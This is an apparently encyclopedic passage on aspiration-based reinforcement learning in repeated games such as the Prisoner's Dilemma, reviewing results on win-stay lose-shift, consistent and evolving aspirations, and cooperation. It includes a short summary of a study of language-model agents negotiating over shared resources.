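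People seem to use a similar rule in rock-paper-scissors. The encyclopedia article *Win–stay, lose–switch* reports that players in a large study followed a variation of the rule instead of the equilibrium strategy of choosing at random. Rock-paper-scissors is a game of pure conflict, so opponents can exploit a predictable player. People may therefore follow the rule out of a general habit, even in games where it doesn't help them.

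### Other aspirations, and aspirations that adapt

Cooperation in the running game depends on an aspiration between 1 and 3. The next table shows what two players with the same fixed aspiration do after one defects by mistake when both meant to cooperate.

| Aspiration | Successful payoffs | Play until the next mistake | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 0, 1, 3, 4 | one player keeps exploiting the other | 4 and 0 |
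| Between 0 and 1 | 1, 3, 4 | mutual defection | 1 each |
| Between 1 and 3 | 3, 4 | mutual cooperation | 3 each |
| Between 3 and 4 | 4 | mutual defection and mutual cooperation in turn | 2 each |
| Above 4 | none | the players take turns exploiting each other | 2 each |

In *The efficiency of adapting aspiration levels*, Posch, Pichler and Sigmund (1999) ask whether selection or learning can move aspirations to a level that leads to an efficient outcome, or in their words, "when can satisficing become optimizing?" Their results for games with two players and two actions suggest that in many kinds of social interaction, rules that use only a player's own payoffs are not enough.

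The difficulty arises in the running game if both players start out defecting with aspirations of 0.5 and each aspiration moves toward the player's own payoffs. Both aspirations rise toward 1, the payoff from mutual defection, but never pass it, so mutual defection continues to satisfy both players.

Very fast adjustment causes a different problem. Suppose each player's aspiration is its payoff from the previous round. After a mistaken defection, the victim gets 0 and then 1. It counts the 1 as a success and keeps defecting, while the other player, whose payoff fell from 4 to 1, switches to cooperation. The players then cycle, each getting 0, 1, 4 and 1 in turn, for an average of 1.5. If adjustment were slower and the players had cooperated for a long time before the mistake, the victim's aspiration would still be above 1, and both players would switch back to cooperation together.

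Posch (1999), in *Win-stay, lose-shift strategies for repeated games*, got better results by letting players with different memory lengths evolve. In his simulations, players with longer memories did very well in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and cooperation prevailed even with frequent mistakes. They also did well when the game kept changing at random, earning payoffs close to the expected Pareto-efficient level. Memories grew longer as mistakes became more frequent. This fits the bandit example with blocks of ten pulls, where one bad payoff is less likely to make the learner switch.

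The aspiration can also come from someone else's payoff. *Win Stay, Lose Shift or Imitation* (Posch, 2001) models a large population whose members meet a new random opponent in every round. A player switches actions if its last payoff was lower than that of the player it compares itself with. In one version, that player is its next opponent. In the other, it is a random member of the population, and the next opponent is someone else.

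The choice of comparison reverses the outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If half the population cooperates at first, Posch's equations give these shares of cooperators:

| Comparison | Round 1 | Round 6 | Round 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next opponent | 50% | 72% | about 99% |
| A random member of the population | 50% | 22% | about 5% |

When a defector who earned 1 compares itself with a cooperator who earned 3, it switches to cooperation in both versions. In the first version, it then plays that same cooperator, so both get 3. In the second, it may meet a defector and get 0, which will probably make it switch back. Players who copy a higher-scoring opponent, instead of just switching, also end up cooperating, and much sooner.

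Posch then added players who always defect. In the first version, some cooperation survives as long as these defectors make up less than half the population. When defectors are rare, the switching players earn more than them under the same condition as Pavlov players do. This condition holds in the running game but not at Axelrod's payoffs.

### Language models in repeated negotiation

Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, looked for win-stay and lose-shift behavior in pairs of AI agents built on language models. In each of four rounds, two agents exchanged messages and then bought resources from a shared supply to complete private projects. If their combined requests for any resource exceeded the supply, both got nothing. The study covered 720 games with three models. In half of the games, the projects stayed the same from round to round, and the following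 figures come only from that half.

The pairs repeated their exact joint purchase after 51.5% of wins, which were rounds in which they stayed within the supply. They changed their purchase after 84.3% of losses, which were rounds that fell short of the highest possible joint reward, including those in which the agents asked for more than the supply.

These definitions overlap, because a round in which both agents earned something but could have earned more together was both a win and a loss. Yao and colleagues counted 339 such rounds. The pairs repeated their purchase after 29.2% of them, but after only 0.6% of the rounds in which they had exceeded the supply. The 84.3% therefore combines losses in which the pairs got nothing, after which they almost always changed their purchase, with losses in which they got less than the maximum, after which they changed it less often.

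The agents clearly responded to failure, but the figures do not establish that they followed an aspiration rule. The figures describe pairs, and a pair counted as shifting if either agent changed its purchase by even one unit. If each agent independently repeated its own purchase 72% of the time, the pair would repeat its joint purchase only 52% of the time. In some of the games, one agent lost its memory after every round, so it could not deliberately repeat a purchase. The agents could also talk and see each other's purchases, which gave them reasons to change that were unrelated to their own last reward.

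Yao and colleagues compare the behavior to Pavlov, a rule that responds well to failure but cannot improve on a mediocre success. But a strict Pavlov player would repeat every success, and these pairs changed course after nearly half of their successes. The comparison fits better for the mediocre successes they did repeat. In a further test with one pairing of models, where both agents saw each other's projects from the start, the rate at which they repeated purchases they could have improved rose from 23.1% to 46.7%. A lack of information about each other's projects therefore does not explain why they settled for less.

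## Aspirations that must equal long-run average payoffs

Two Bush–Mosteller players with a fixed aspiration of 2 eventually earn 3 each in every round of the running Prisoner's Dilemma, while players with an aspiration of 3.5 average less than 2. Neither pair would have much reason to keep its aspiration after seeing its results. Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (1994), in *Aspirations, Adaptive Learning and Cooperation in Repeated Games*, therefore look for aspirations consistent with the players' experience. Each player's aspiration stays fixed during play, but it must equal the average payoff the player earns in the long run by learning with that aspiration.

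Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (1998), in *Reinforcement Behavior in Repeated Games*, picture this requirement as a sequence of generations. Each new pair of players inherits the average payoffs of earlier pairs as its aspirations, and the aspirations are consistent if the new pair earns the same averages. The requirement identifies where this process could settle but doesn't describe how aspirations get there.

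For a lone decision maker, consistency can be enough to ensure the best outcome. If two arms always yield 0.8 and 0.4, a learner that occasionally tries both has only one consistent aspiration, 0.8. When payoffs are random, consistency may not be enough. In the running bandit, the aspiration of Börgers and Sarin's learner also comes to equal its average payoff, but the learner still plays the worse arm in 31% of rounds. Bendor and colleagues' games have no random payoffs, so any failure to reach a best reply there comes from the other player's learning.

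### The learning rule

The 1994 paper covers two-player games with any finite number of actions and any learning rule that meets a few conditions. After a success, the probability of the chosen action must rise at least at a certain rate. After a failure, every other action must have a positive probability in the next round. One bad result cannot rule out an action that the player was using often, and the player's response must vary smoothly with the player's aspiration. The Bush–Mosteller rule meets them all.

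Experimental support for such rules depends on what people know. Bendor and colleagues cite experiments by Mookherjee and Sopher on games of pure conflict. Reinforcement described the subjects' play satisfactorily when they knew neither the payoff table nor the opponent's choices. When they knew both and had many actions, reinforcement did worse than a model in which players form beliefs about the opponent and act on those beliefs. The theorems below therefore apply most naturally to players who see little more than their own payoffs.

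### Why trembles are needed

Suppose one player aspires to 0 and always cooperates, while the other aspires to 4 and always defects. Each gets exactly the payoff it aspires to, so neither changes its behavior, and each player's aspiration equals its average payoff. The same reasoning works for any other pair of actions, so without some disturbance, requiring aspirations to equal average payoffs doesn't rule out any pair.

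Bendor and colleagues add trembles to remove this difficulty. In each round, each player has a small probability ε of discarding what it has learned and drawing new choice probabilities at random. This could represent a lapse of memory, an experiment, or the arrival of a new player with the same aspiration and no experience.

Both players restart in the same round with probability ε², which erases all effects of the starting point. The aspirations and ε therefore determine a single long-run distribution of the players' choice probabilities and a single long-run average payoff for each player. With ε = 0.001, a joint restart happens about once in a million rounds, so convergence may take very many rounds.

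Bendor and colleagues then let ε shrink toward zero and give two definitions of consistency:

- In an equilibrium with consistent aspirations, each player's aspiration equals its average payoff exactly at every step of a sequence of shrinking tremble probabilities. The aspirations may change slightly from step to step. This is the strict definition.
- In an equilibrium with nearly consistent aspirations, the two have to be equal only in the limit. Players who aspire to 3 and average 2.9, then 2.99, then 2.999 as trembles become rarer meet this weaker definition.

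Every game has at least one equilibrium of the strict kind. Each player's average payoff varies continuously with the aspirations and always lies between the lowest and highest payoffs in the game. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem therefore implies that some pair of aspirations equals the pair of average payoffs it produces.

### Where play ends when aspirations are fixed

The main theorem about the learning process leaves out trembles and allows any fixed aspirations, consistent or not, as long as no payoff exactly equals a player's aspiration. It concerns games that contain at least one of the following:

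- an outcome that satisfies both players;
- an action that always satisfies the player who takes it and never satisfies the other, whatever the other does.

With probability 1, play eventually repeats one such outcome forever, or one player eventually repeats one such action forever. If there are several, chance and the starting point determine which.

In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, the second possibility arises if player A aspires to 0.5 and player B to 3.5. When A defects, it gets 4 or 1, which are both above its aspiration, while B gets 0 or 1, which are both below B's. A therefore ends up defecting in every round, while B keeps switching. With the Bush–Mosteller rule and small learning steps, B cooperates about 46% of the time, so A averages about 2.4 and B about 0.5. These aspirations are far from consistent, since A averages much more than it aspires to and B much less.

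In the first of the proof's two steps, Bendor and colleagues show that, from any starting point, the players have at least some minimum chance of becoming reasonably likely, within four rounds, to choose a satisfactory outcome or action of the kind described. Dissatisfied players try other actions and satisfied players repeat theirs, so the right combination can always come up. For example, two Pavlov players return to mutual cooperation in this way after a mistaken defection.

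The other step shows that a run of the satisfactory outcome can last forever. Let p be the probability that the players choose it in the next round. Each time they do, this probability rises from p to at least p^k, where k is below 1. The chance that they choose it in every round from now on is therefore at least

p × p^k × p^(k²) × … = p^(1/(1 − k)).

This is positive whenever p is. If an attempt fails, the players get another one with the same minimum chance of success, so the probability that they fail forever is zero.

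For the Bush–Mosteller rule, k is 1 minus the product of the learning rate and the stimulus. With an aspiration of 2 and a learning rate of 0.5, mutual cooperation has a stimulus of 0.5, so k is 0.75 and the exponent is 4. Two players who each cooperate with probability 0.9 have p = 0.81, and 0.81⁴ is 43%, close to the 44% that Izquierdo and colleagues gave for this case.

The theorem also covers games in which every payoff is 0 or 1, where any aspiration between 0 and 1 separates success from failure in the same way. An outcome that satisfies both players gives each a payoff of 1, the highest in the game, so it is a Nash equilibrium. If such a game has neither a mutually satisfactory outcome nor an action of the other kind, a player can keep playing even an action that is always worse than another, because the better action sometimes yields 0 and the player then experiments again. Robbins's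 two-coin learner keeps returning to the worse coin for a similar reason.

### A defection near mutual cooperation

If both players in the running Prisoner's Dilemma aspire to slightly less than 3, mutual cooperation is the only outcome that satisfies both. Defection does not always satisfy the defector, because it yields only 1 when the other player defects too. Without trembles, the players must therefore end up at mutual cooperation and earn 3 each, slightly more than they aspire to.

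A cooperating player could still earn 4 by defecting, and a reinforcement learner that tries this becomes more likely to repeat it. But the gain doesn't last. Suppose both players use the Bush–Mosteller rule with aspirations of 2.9 and a learning rate of 0.5. Both are certain to cooperate until player 1 trembles and becomes certain to defect. The table shows one likely course of events.

| Round | Actions of players 1 and 2 | Payoffs | Player 1's chance of cooperating next | Player 2's chance of cooperating next |
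|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defect, cooperate | 4, 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | defect, defect | 1, 1 | 33% | 66% |
| 3 | defect, defect | 1, 1 | 55% | 77% |

The players go through the same stages as two Pavlov players after a mistake, but they return to cooperation gradually. Compared with uninterrupted cooperation, Player 1 gains 1 in the first round and loses 2 in each of the next two rounds.

Player 2 defects because cooperation has just yielded 0, and it would have reacted the same way to a payoff of 0 from any other cause. Neither player makes threats or needs to know what the other did, though an observer might conclude that player 2 had punished player 1 and then forgiven it. Calculating players can support cooperation by threatening such punishment, as in the first section.

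This reaction depends on the same two players continuing to meet. In a large population whose members meet a new partner every round, a defector moves on before its victim reacts, so it keeps its gain and defection spreads. Bendor and colleagues also expect cooperation to be harder in larger groups, because one player's defection affects the others less and many players have to return to cooperation together. If each player cooperates with probability 0.5, two players both cooperate in one round out of four, but ten players all cooperate in only about one out of a thousand. With infinitely many players, only Nash equilibria remain possible in the long run.

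Long memories weaken the effect too. A player who gives the same weight to every past round hardly reacts to a single defection after 1,000 rounds of cooperation, so the defector can exploit that player for some time.

### Why mutual cooperation is consistent

With aspirations of 2.9 and very rare trembles, the players average nearly 3, so their aspirations are close to their average payoffs, but the strict definition requires the two to be exactly equal. To show that exact equality is possible, Bendor and colleagues hold the aspiration at 2.9 and vary the tremble probability.

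When trembles are very rare, the average is above 2.9. If both players restarted in every round and all four outcomes were equally likely, they would average 2. The average changes continuously between these extremes, so it is exactly 2.9 at some tremble probability. The same argument works for aspirations of 2.99, 2.999 and so on. As the aspiration approaches 3, the tremble probability must go to zero, because the average can be 3 only if the players never leave mutual cooperation.

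This proof works in any symmetric game, for any efficient outcome that gives both players the same payoff, provided that some other possible payoffs are worse for both. For asymmetric games, Bendor and colleagues have a similar result under the weaker definition. It applies to every efficient pair of actions that gives each player more than that player could guarantee itself. They leave open whether this result also holds under the strict definition.

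None of these results limits how long the players take to reach cooperation, and consistency can make the wait longer. When the aspiration is close to 3, a payoff of 3 barely exceeds it and so does little to reinforce cooperation. Suppose two Bush–Mosteller players with a learning rate of 0.5 each start with a 50% chance of cooperating. The chance that both cooperate in every round is 0.8% with an aspiration of 2, about 0.0008% with 2.5 and about 4 in 10³⁰ with 2.9. Rounds of mutual defection can first make both players more likely to cooperate, which improves these chances, but trembles must still be extraordinarily rare for the average payoff to come close to 3. The equilibrium is therefore a limiting case that real players may not get near.

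### Mutual defection and the number of trembles

In a more detailed analysis of two-action games, Bendor and colleagues let players choose their probabilities only from a finite list that includes 0 and 1. A player can therefore become certain to cooperate, which cannot happen in finite time under the ordinary Bush–Mosteller rule. They also add inertia, so a player sometimes leaves its probabilities unchanged, and always does so when its payoff equals its aspiration.

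Under these assumptions, mutual cooperation is a consistent outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma by the strict definition, and mutual defection is a consistent outcome by the weaker definition.

With aspirations of 1, mutual cooperation and mutual defection can both last until a tremble occurs. One tremble is enough to end mutual cooperation, but ending mutual defection takes two at about the same time. Izquierdo and colleagues later found the same asymmetry with aspirations of 0.5. As trembles become rarer, double trembles become rarer much faster than single ones, so the players spend almost all their time at mutual defection and average a payoff of 1.

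The following average payoffs for the running game show which aspirations are consistent if both players have the same aspiration. The last row assumes the Bush–Mosteller rule with small learning steps.

| Aspiration of both players | Average payoff with very rare trembles | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 1 | yes, by the weaker definition |
| 2 | 3 | no |
| 3 | 3 | yes, by both definitions |
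| 3.5 | about 1.9 | no |

It is less clear whether mutual defection also meets the strict definition. Bendor and colleagues state that it does "under additional restrictions", which they do not list, and offer the proof on request. The running game suggests why restrictions are necessary. Any tremble away from mutual defection leads to outcomes in which the two players average more than 1, so their long-run average is slightly above 1, and the strict definition requires their aspirations to be slightly above 1 too. Mutual defection then slightly disappoints both players, and only mutual cooperation satisfies both. They can remain at mutual defection only if they respond very weakly to very small disappointments.

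Near mutual cooperation, trembles instead lower the average payoff to slightly below 3. The matching aspirations are then also slightly below 3, so mutual cooperation counts as a success. Requiring aspirations to equal average payoffs exactly therefore favors cooperation over defection.

The result for mutual defection is part of a more general one. Suppose mutual cooperation pays more than mutual defection, and a player who cooperates with a defector gets 0, less than either. Mutual defection is then consistent by the weaker definition exactly when defecting on a cooperator pays more than mutual defection does. (Bendor and colleagues leave out ties.)

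In the Stag Hunt from the section on Bush–Mosteller learning, mutual cooperation pays 4, defecting on a cooperator 3 and mutual defection 1. Both mutual outcomes are consistent because 3 is more than 1. If defecting on a cooperator paid only 0.5, a single tremble could end mutual defection. When one of two defecting players with aspirations of 1 trembled toward cooperation, the other would get 0.5, be dissatisfied too, and might try cooperation while inertia kept the first player cooperating. Both would then get 4. The players would therefore average more than 1 in the long run, so mutual cooperation would be the only consistent outcome.

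Bendor and colleagues contrast this with models by Kandori, Mailath and Rob and by Young, in which rare mistakes select a single long-run outcome. Here, two outcomes can survive because each has its own aspirations. The worse one can survive even if cooperation is also the safer choice. If defecting on a cooperator in the Stag Hunt paid 2, a player whose opponent chose by coin toss would earn 2 on average by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting, yet mutual defection would remain consistent.

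### Why most inefficient mixtures are excluded

Calculating players can sustain a large range of average payoffs in a repeated game, as the folk theorems establish. For example, two patient players in the Prisoner's Dilemma could take turns exploiting each other and average 2 each, under the threat of permanent mutual defection if either deviated. Aspiration learners can't sustain this outcome, because with aspirations of 2 they end up at mutual cooperation and average 3.

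Bendor and colleagues prove that, in every two-player game with a finite number of actions, a pair of average payoffs cannot be consistent, even by the weaker definition, if some pair of actions would give both players more and neither average equals one of that player's payoffs in the game. The proof relies mostly on the lock-in theorem. Suppose the aspirations equal two such averages. Then at least one outcome satisfies both players, so without trembles play ends either in a mutually satisfactory outcome or with one player permanently using an action that always satisfies only that player. Because the two players can't both have such an action, at least one player earns more than it aspires to in every possible ending, so its aspiration cannot equal its average payoff.

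In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, this excludes almost all inefficient average payoffs except 1 for each player. If both players have the same average payoff, it must be 1 or 3.

Some unequal averages remain possible. If one player cooperates in every round and the other defects in half, their average payoffs are 1.5 and 3.5. No single outcome gives both players more than these averages, so the theorem does not apply. Bendor and colleagues show that in any unequal consistent outcome, one player averages more than 3, the other averages between 1 and 3, and the players move between different states. Bendor and colleagues do not show that such an outcome exists.

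### Protected Nash equilibria

The 1998 paper replaces constant trembles with a single small change to one player's choice probabilities, starting from a consistent outcome. The outcome is stable if play eventually returns to it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are the only repeated pairs of actions that are stable.

Bendor and colleagues show that a pair of actions can meet this condition only if it is efficient or a protected Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is protected if a player who deviates from it always loses and never hurts the other player. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is protected, because a player who switches to cooperation drops from 1 to 0 and raises the other's payoff from 1 to 4. The other player has no reason to react, and the deviator returns to defection on its own. In the Stag Hunt where defecting on a cooperator pays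 0.5, mutual defection is still a Nash equilibrium, but it isn't protected. A player who switches to cooperation lowers the other's payoff from 1 to 0.5, so both are disappointed, which can lead both to cooperate.

An inefficient outcome thus survives only if one player's mistake does not disturb the other. This has several consequences:

- If both players always receive the same payoff, anyone who deviates to their own loss also hurts the other player. No such equilibrium is protected, so only the most efficient pair of actions is stable.
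- In a class of group tasks with several levels of effort, only full cooperation and full defection are stable among the pairs of actions. Intermediate levels of effort are not.
- In a standard model of electoral competition, the only stable outcome is the policy that the median voter prefers.

Bendor and colleagues also apply the result to oligopoly, where it predicts collusion.

### How initial aspirations decide the outcome

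In *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games*, Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (2001) let aspirations adjust between long blocks of play. Players keep their aspirations fixed within each block, then adjust them by an amount that depends on the difference between their average payoffs and their aspirations. The learning rule still includes inertia and small random disturbances.

A steady state in which the players repeat one pair of actions must give each player at least the payoff it could guarantee itself, and the pair must be either efficient or a protected Nash equilibrium. The first requirement rules out permanent exploitation in the running Prisoner's Dilemma example. The outcome with payoffs of 4 and 0 is efficient, but the cooperator could guarantee itself 1 by defecting.

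The converse is almost true. Every efficient pair of actions that gives both players strictly more than they could guarantee themselves is a steady state, and so is every strict protected Nash equilibrium, meaning one in which a deviating player always loses. The unfair outcome in Chicken, with payoffs of 4 and 1, meets neither condition. It is efficient, but the cooperator gets only the 1 it could guarantee itself. The equilibrium is also not protected, because the cooperator can reduce the other player's payoff to 0 by defecting.

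Each of the steady states covered by the converse attracts the process from a range of initial aspirations. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose both players move their aspirations halfway toward their average payoffs after each block, and blocks are long enough to produce the averages in the earlier table. Aspirations that start at 2 rise to 2.5, 2.75 and about 2.88, and continue toward 3 while the players cooperate. Aspirations that start at 0.5 rise to 0.75, 0.875 and about 0.94, and the players remain at mutual defection. Aspirations that start at 3.5 fall to about 2.7, because no outcome satisfies both players, and then rise toward 3.

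The starting choice probabilities matter much less. Given enough time, two players who begin by defecting but aspire to 2 will learn to cooperate, and two who begin by cooperating but aspire to 0.5 will learn to defect.

Block length matters here. With a learning rate of 1/16 and an aspiration of 2, simulated Bush–Mosteller players were still cooperating only about 37% of the time after two million rounds. If a block ended at that point, they would average about 1.73 and lower their aspirations. Over more such blocks, their aspirations would approach 1.67. At that aspiration, the learning rule has a rest point where both players cooperate in a third of all rounds and average exactly 1.67. The theorem excludes this outcome in the long run, but slow learners could keep earning average payoffs that match their aspirations, block after block, without ever reaching mutual cooperation.

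## Aspirations that move while the game is played

With aspirations fixed at 1, two players in the running Prisoner's Dilemma can leave mutual defection only if both tremble at about the same time. Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998), in *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation*, let each aspiration change after every round. One small disturbance is then enough to end mutual defection, because when a player profits from the other's attempt to cooperate, that player's aspiration also rises.

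### The rule and the theorem

A player in this model remembers only its last action, the payoff from that action and its aspiration. After each round, three things happen:

1. The player repeats its action if the payoff reached its aspiration. If the payoff fell short, the player switches with a probability that rises with the shortfall but always stays below 1.
2. Its aspiration moves toward the payoff: new aspiration = λ × old aspiration + (1 − λ) × payoff, with λ between 0 and 1. A λ close to 1 means slow adjustment.
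3. Occasionally, with a small probability η, a shock moves the aspiration to a random level around the current one.

In a 1996 working paper, Ray, Mookherjee and colleagues present the theorem that, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players cooperate most of the time in the long run if aspirations adjust slowly enough and shocks are rare enough. A 1998 summary by Ray, Karandikar and colleagues adds that the model also covers games of coordination and common interest.

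Without shocks, any of the four outcomes can last forever. Even a player who cooperates with a constant defector has no reason to change once its aspiration has fallen to 0. Napel (2002) applies the same rule to another game in *Aspiration Adaptation in the Ultimatum Minigame* and calls such a state a convention, meaning that both players get exactly what they aspire to. Play without shocks always ends in a convention, but the starting point affects which one.

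The limit on the switching probability in step 1 keeps players from always switching at the same time. If two players in a coordination game failed to match and always switched after a failure, they would swap actions every round and never match.

### Why both kinds of shock lead to cooperation

Suppose both players defect and aspire to 1, and a shock raises player 1's aspiration to 1.5. A payoff of 1 now disappoints player 1, who eventually tries cooperation, gets 0 and goes back to defecting. But player 2 received 4 while player 1 cooperated, so player 2's aspiration is now above 1 too, and mutual defection disappoints both. Sooner or later they switch to cooperation in the same round. The payoff of 3 is more than either aspires to, so they keep cooperating, and their aspirations rise toward 3.

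A shock can also interrupt mutual cooperation. If player 1's aspiration rises from 3 to 3.5, player 1 soon defects and gets 4, while player 2 gets 0 and soon defects as well. No outcome now satisfies both players. For simplicity, suppose a disappointed player switches half the time, however large the shortfall. Player 1 then averages about 2.2 and player 2 averages 1.5, and their aspirations drift toward these values. With λ = 0.99, player 1's aspiration falls below 3 after about 47 rounds, when player 2's is about 2.4. Mutual cooperation then satisfies both, so they stay with it the next time they reach it.

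A downward shock to a player's aspiration disrupts neither mutual cooperation nor mutual defection, because the player is still satisfied and its aspiration recovers. An upward shock can interrupt either one, but play normally ends up in mutual cooperation afterwards.

### What the two conditions do

When aspirations adjust slowly, a disappointed player has time to try something else before it gets used to a low payoff. Suppose a player at mutual defection, where the payoff is 1, aspires to 1.2 and switches with a probability of half the shortfall. With λ = 0.9, its aspiration falls toward 1 so quickly that the player has a 36% chance of never trying cooperation. With λ = 0.99, this chance is about 1 in 29,000.

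The failed attempts also lower the aspiration. A player who aspires to 1.5 and spends half its rounds cooperating with a defector averages 0.5. Its aspiration drops below 1 after about 7 rounds with λ = 0.9 and about 70 with λ = 0.99. The players must reach mutual cooperation before then, or player 1 will find mutual defection satisfactory again.

Shocks must be rare because each upward shock during mutual cooperation disrupts play for a while. If η is 0.001 for each player and half of all shocks are upward, one of the two players gets an upward shock about once in 1,000 rounds. With λ = 0.99, each such shock disrupts about 50 rounds, so the players spend about 5% of their time recovering. This share rises to about a third if η is 0.01. Raising λ to 0.999 instead has the same effect, because recovery then takes ten times as long. The more slowly aspirations adjust, the rarer shocks must be.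 Napel's version of the theorem first lets η go to zero for a given λ and then lets λ approach 1.

### When players disagree about the best outcome

The Prisoner's Dilemma has only one efficient outcome that gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves. Napel studies a bargaining game with two competing efficient outcomes. Player 1 makes a high or a low offer. A high offer gives each player 2. If player 2 accepts a low offer, player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 1. If player 2 rejects it, both get 0. Game theorists usually predict that player 1 makes the low offer and player 2 accepts, since 1 is better than 0. But in experiments, people often make equal offers.

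Napel proves that disagreement takes up a vanishing share of play when shocks are rare and aspirations adjust slowly. Which division of the surplus prevails depends on how large the shocks can be at each one. If shocks can be large during the equal division but are always small during the unequal one, the players spend nearly all their time at the unequal division. If the shock sizes are reversed, they spend nearly all their time at the equal division. If shocks can be large during both, each division keeps a share of play.

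Napel simulated 20 million rounds with λ = 0.8, a 5% chance of a shock for each player in every round, and a probability of at least 70% that a disappointed player repeats its action. The players divided the surplus equally in 61.8% of rounds, divided it unequally in 36.7%, and disagreed in 1.5%.

Further simulations varied the players' traits. A player did better on average if it was slow to lower its aspiration and reluctant to switch after a large disappointment. When neither player will give in, the more patient one usually gets its preferred division, although two stubborn players disagree more often. Players also gained from larger and more frequent shocks to their own aspirations. An upward shock can start a dispute that leads to a better division, while the other player usually doesn't notice a downward shock.

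### Aspirations that follow something else

In a common-interest game, the same outcome is best for everyone. For example, two players might get 3 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and 0 if they fail to match. Players who start with aspirations of 0.5 may settle for B, while those who start with high aspirations reject B and keep searching. *Satisficing Leads to Cooperation in Mutual Interests Games* (Pazgal, 1997) and *Satisficing and optimality in 2 × 2 common interest games* (Kim, 1999) both study such games with high initial aspirations. Napel describes their findings as similar to those of Karandikar and colleagues.

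Pazgal's players base their aspirations on the highest payoff they have experienced. This suits a common-interest game, where both players can get their highest payoff at the same time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the highest payoff is 4, which a player gets only when the other gets 0. If both players have received 4 before and aspire to nearly that much, no outcome satisfies both.

Palomino and Vega-Redondo (1999), in *Convergence of aspirations and (partial) cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma*, study a large population in which people meet new partners every round. Everyone shares one aspiration, which follows a statistic such as the population's average payoff. According to the working paper (Vega Redondo and Palomino, 1996), if people respond strongly enough, the share who cooperate settles at a constant level that is always below half.

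The running example shows where this limit comes from. If a share x of the population cooperates, the average payoff is 1 + 2x. A cooperator who meets a defector gets 0 and falls short by 1 + 2x. A defector who meets a defector gets 1 and falls short by only 2x. Everyone else is satisfied. If f is the probability of switching after a given shortfall, the moves in the two directions balance when

x × f(1 + 2x) = (1 − x) × f(2x).

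Since f rises with the shortfall, f(1 + 2x) is larger than f(2x), so x must be below one half. If f is proportional to the shortfall, a quarter of the population cooperates and the average payoff is 1.5. If f is proportional to the square of the shortfall, people hardly react to small disappointments, and cooperation dies out.

The share approaches one half only if players respond almost as strongly to small disappointments as to large ones. It cannot exceed one half because a cooperator who has just earned 3 may meet a defector next, whereas in a fixed pair two satisfied cooperators meet each other again.

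Oechssler's *Cooperation as a result of learning with aspiration levels* (2002) also uses the population's average payoff. In Cho and Matsui's *Learning aspiration in repeated games* (2005), as in Kim's model, the aspiration follows the average payoff over time. Each new payoff therefore counts for less, so adjustment slows without anyone choosing a λ. After 1,000 rounds of mutual cooperation, a payoff of 0 lowers an aspiration of 3 by only 0.003. But a bad start takes a long time to fade. Two players who defect for 1,000 rounds and then cooperate need another 1,000 rounds to raise their average to 2.

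### How fast and how sensitive

In *Numerical analysis of a reinforcement learning model with the dynamic aspiration*, Masuda and Nakamura (2011) ask how fast aspirations can adjust before cooperation fails. Their learners follow the Bush–Mosteller rule with the same S-shaped stimulus that Ezaki and colleagues used, in which a higher sensitivity β means a stronger reaction. The adjustment speed h, which equals 1 − λ, is the weight of the latest payoff in the new aspiration. Payoffs are Axelrod's 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the initial aspiration is their average, 2.25.

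Two such learners mostly cooperated if h was small and β was above about 2.7. At β = 3, a payoff 1 below the player's aspiration gives a stimulus of −0.995, so the player almost always switches. With these settings, cooperation was common within 100 rounds, and it survived fairly well when players carried out the wrong action 10% of the time. Macy and Flache's version of the rule, which responds less strongly, led to much less cooperation.

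The speed can also be too low. With h below about 0.03, aspirations had not settled after 1,000 rounds, so the result depended on where they started. An initial aspiration between 1 and 3 led to cooperation, but other starting values often did not.

Masuda and Nakamura then matched a learner with h = 0.3 and β = 3 against simple fixed strategies for 1,000 rounds, with 2% errors:

| Opponent | Learner's behavior | Learner's average payoff |
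|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | rarely cooperates | more than 4.5 |
| Always defects | rarely cooperates | about 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | cooperates about half the time | about 2.5 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | usually cooperates | close to the 3 from mutual cooperation |

A Pavlov player, whose aspiration is fixed, would average about 4 against an unconditional cooperator and 0.5 against a constant defector. The learner does better because its aspiration adapts to the opponent. Once it has earned 5 from the cooperator, its aspiration rises above 3, so cooperation no longer satisfies it. Against the defector, its aspiration falls toward 1, so mutual defection satisfies it. Among the opponents in the table, the learner clearly falls short only against tit-for-tat, where steady cooperation would have earned 3.

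In evolutionary simulations, Masuda and Nakamura placed 25 of the learners among about 2,600 players whose fixed rules used only the last round, and let players copy strategies that earned more. The learners eventually dominated in both runs shown, one with 256 types of fixed rule and one with 1,296. But there were no mutations, so no new strategy could arise to exploit them.

### One mistake on the way to cooperation

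In *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels*, Tanabe and Masuda (2012) calculate a speed limit for players who always switch after a disappointment. They consider a mistaken action rather than a shock to an aspiration. The table applies their argument to the running Prisoner's Dilemma example with h = 0.1. Both players have been defecting, and their aspirations have risen almost to 1, when player 2 cooperates by mistake.

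| Round | Actions of players 1 and 2 | Payoffs | Aspirations afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defect, cooperate | 4, 0 | 1.30, 0.90 |
| 2 | defect, defect | 1, 1 | 1.27, 0.91 |
| 3 | cooperate, defect | 0, 4 | 1.14, 1.22 |
| 4 | defect, defect | 1, 1 | 1.13, 1.20 |
| 5 | cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 1.32, 1.38 |

The mistake raises player 1's aspiration, so player 1 cooperates in round 3. This raises player 2's aspiration. Mutual defection in round 4 then disappoints both players, so both cooperate in round 5.

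This works only if player 1's aspiration is still above 1 after the payoff of 0 in round 3. Tanabe and Masuda show that this requires

(1 − h)² > (mutual-defection payoff − payoff for cooperating with a defector) / (temptation payoff − mutual-defection payoff).

The right side is 1/3 in the running example, so h must be below about 0.42. If aspirations adjust faster, the players keep taking turns cooperating alone and average 1.5, as they do when each aspiration equals the previous payoff.

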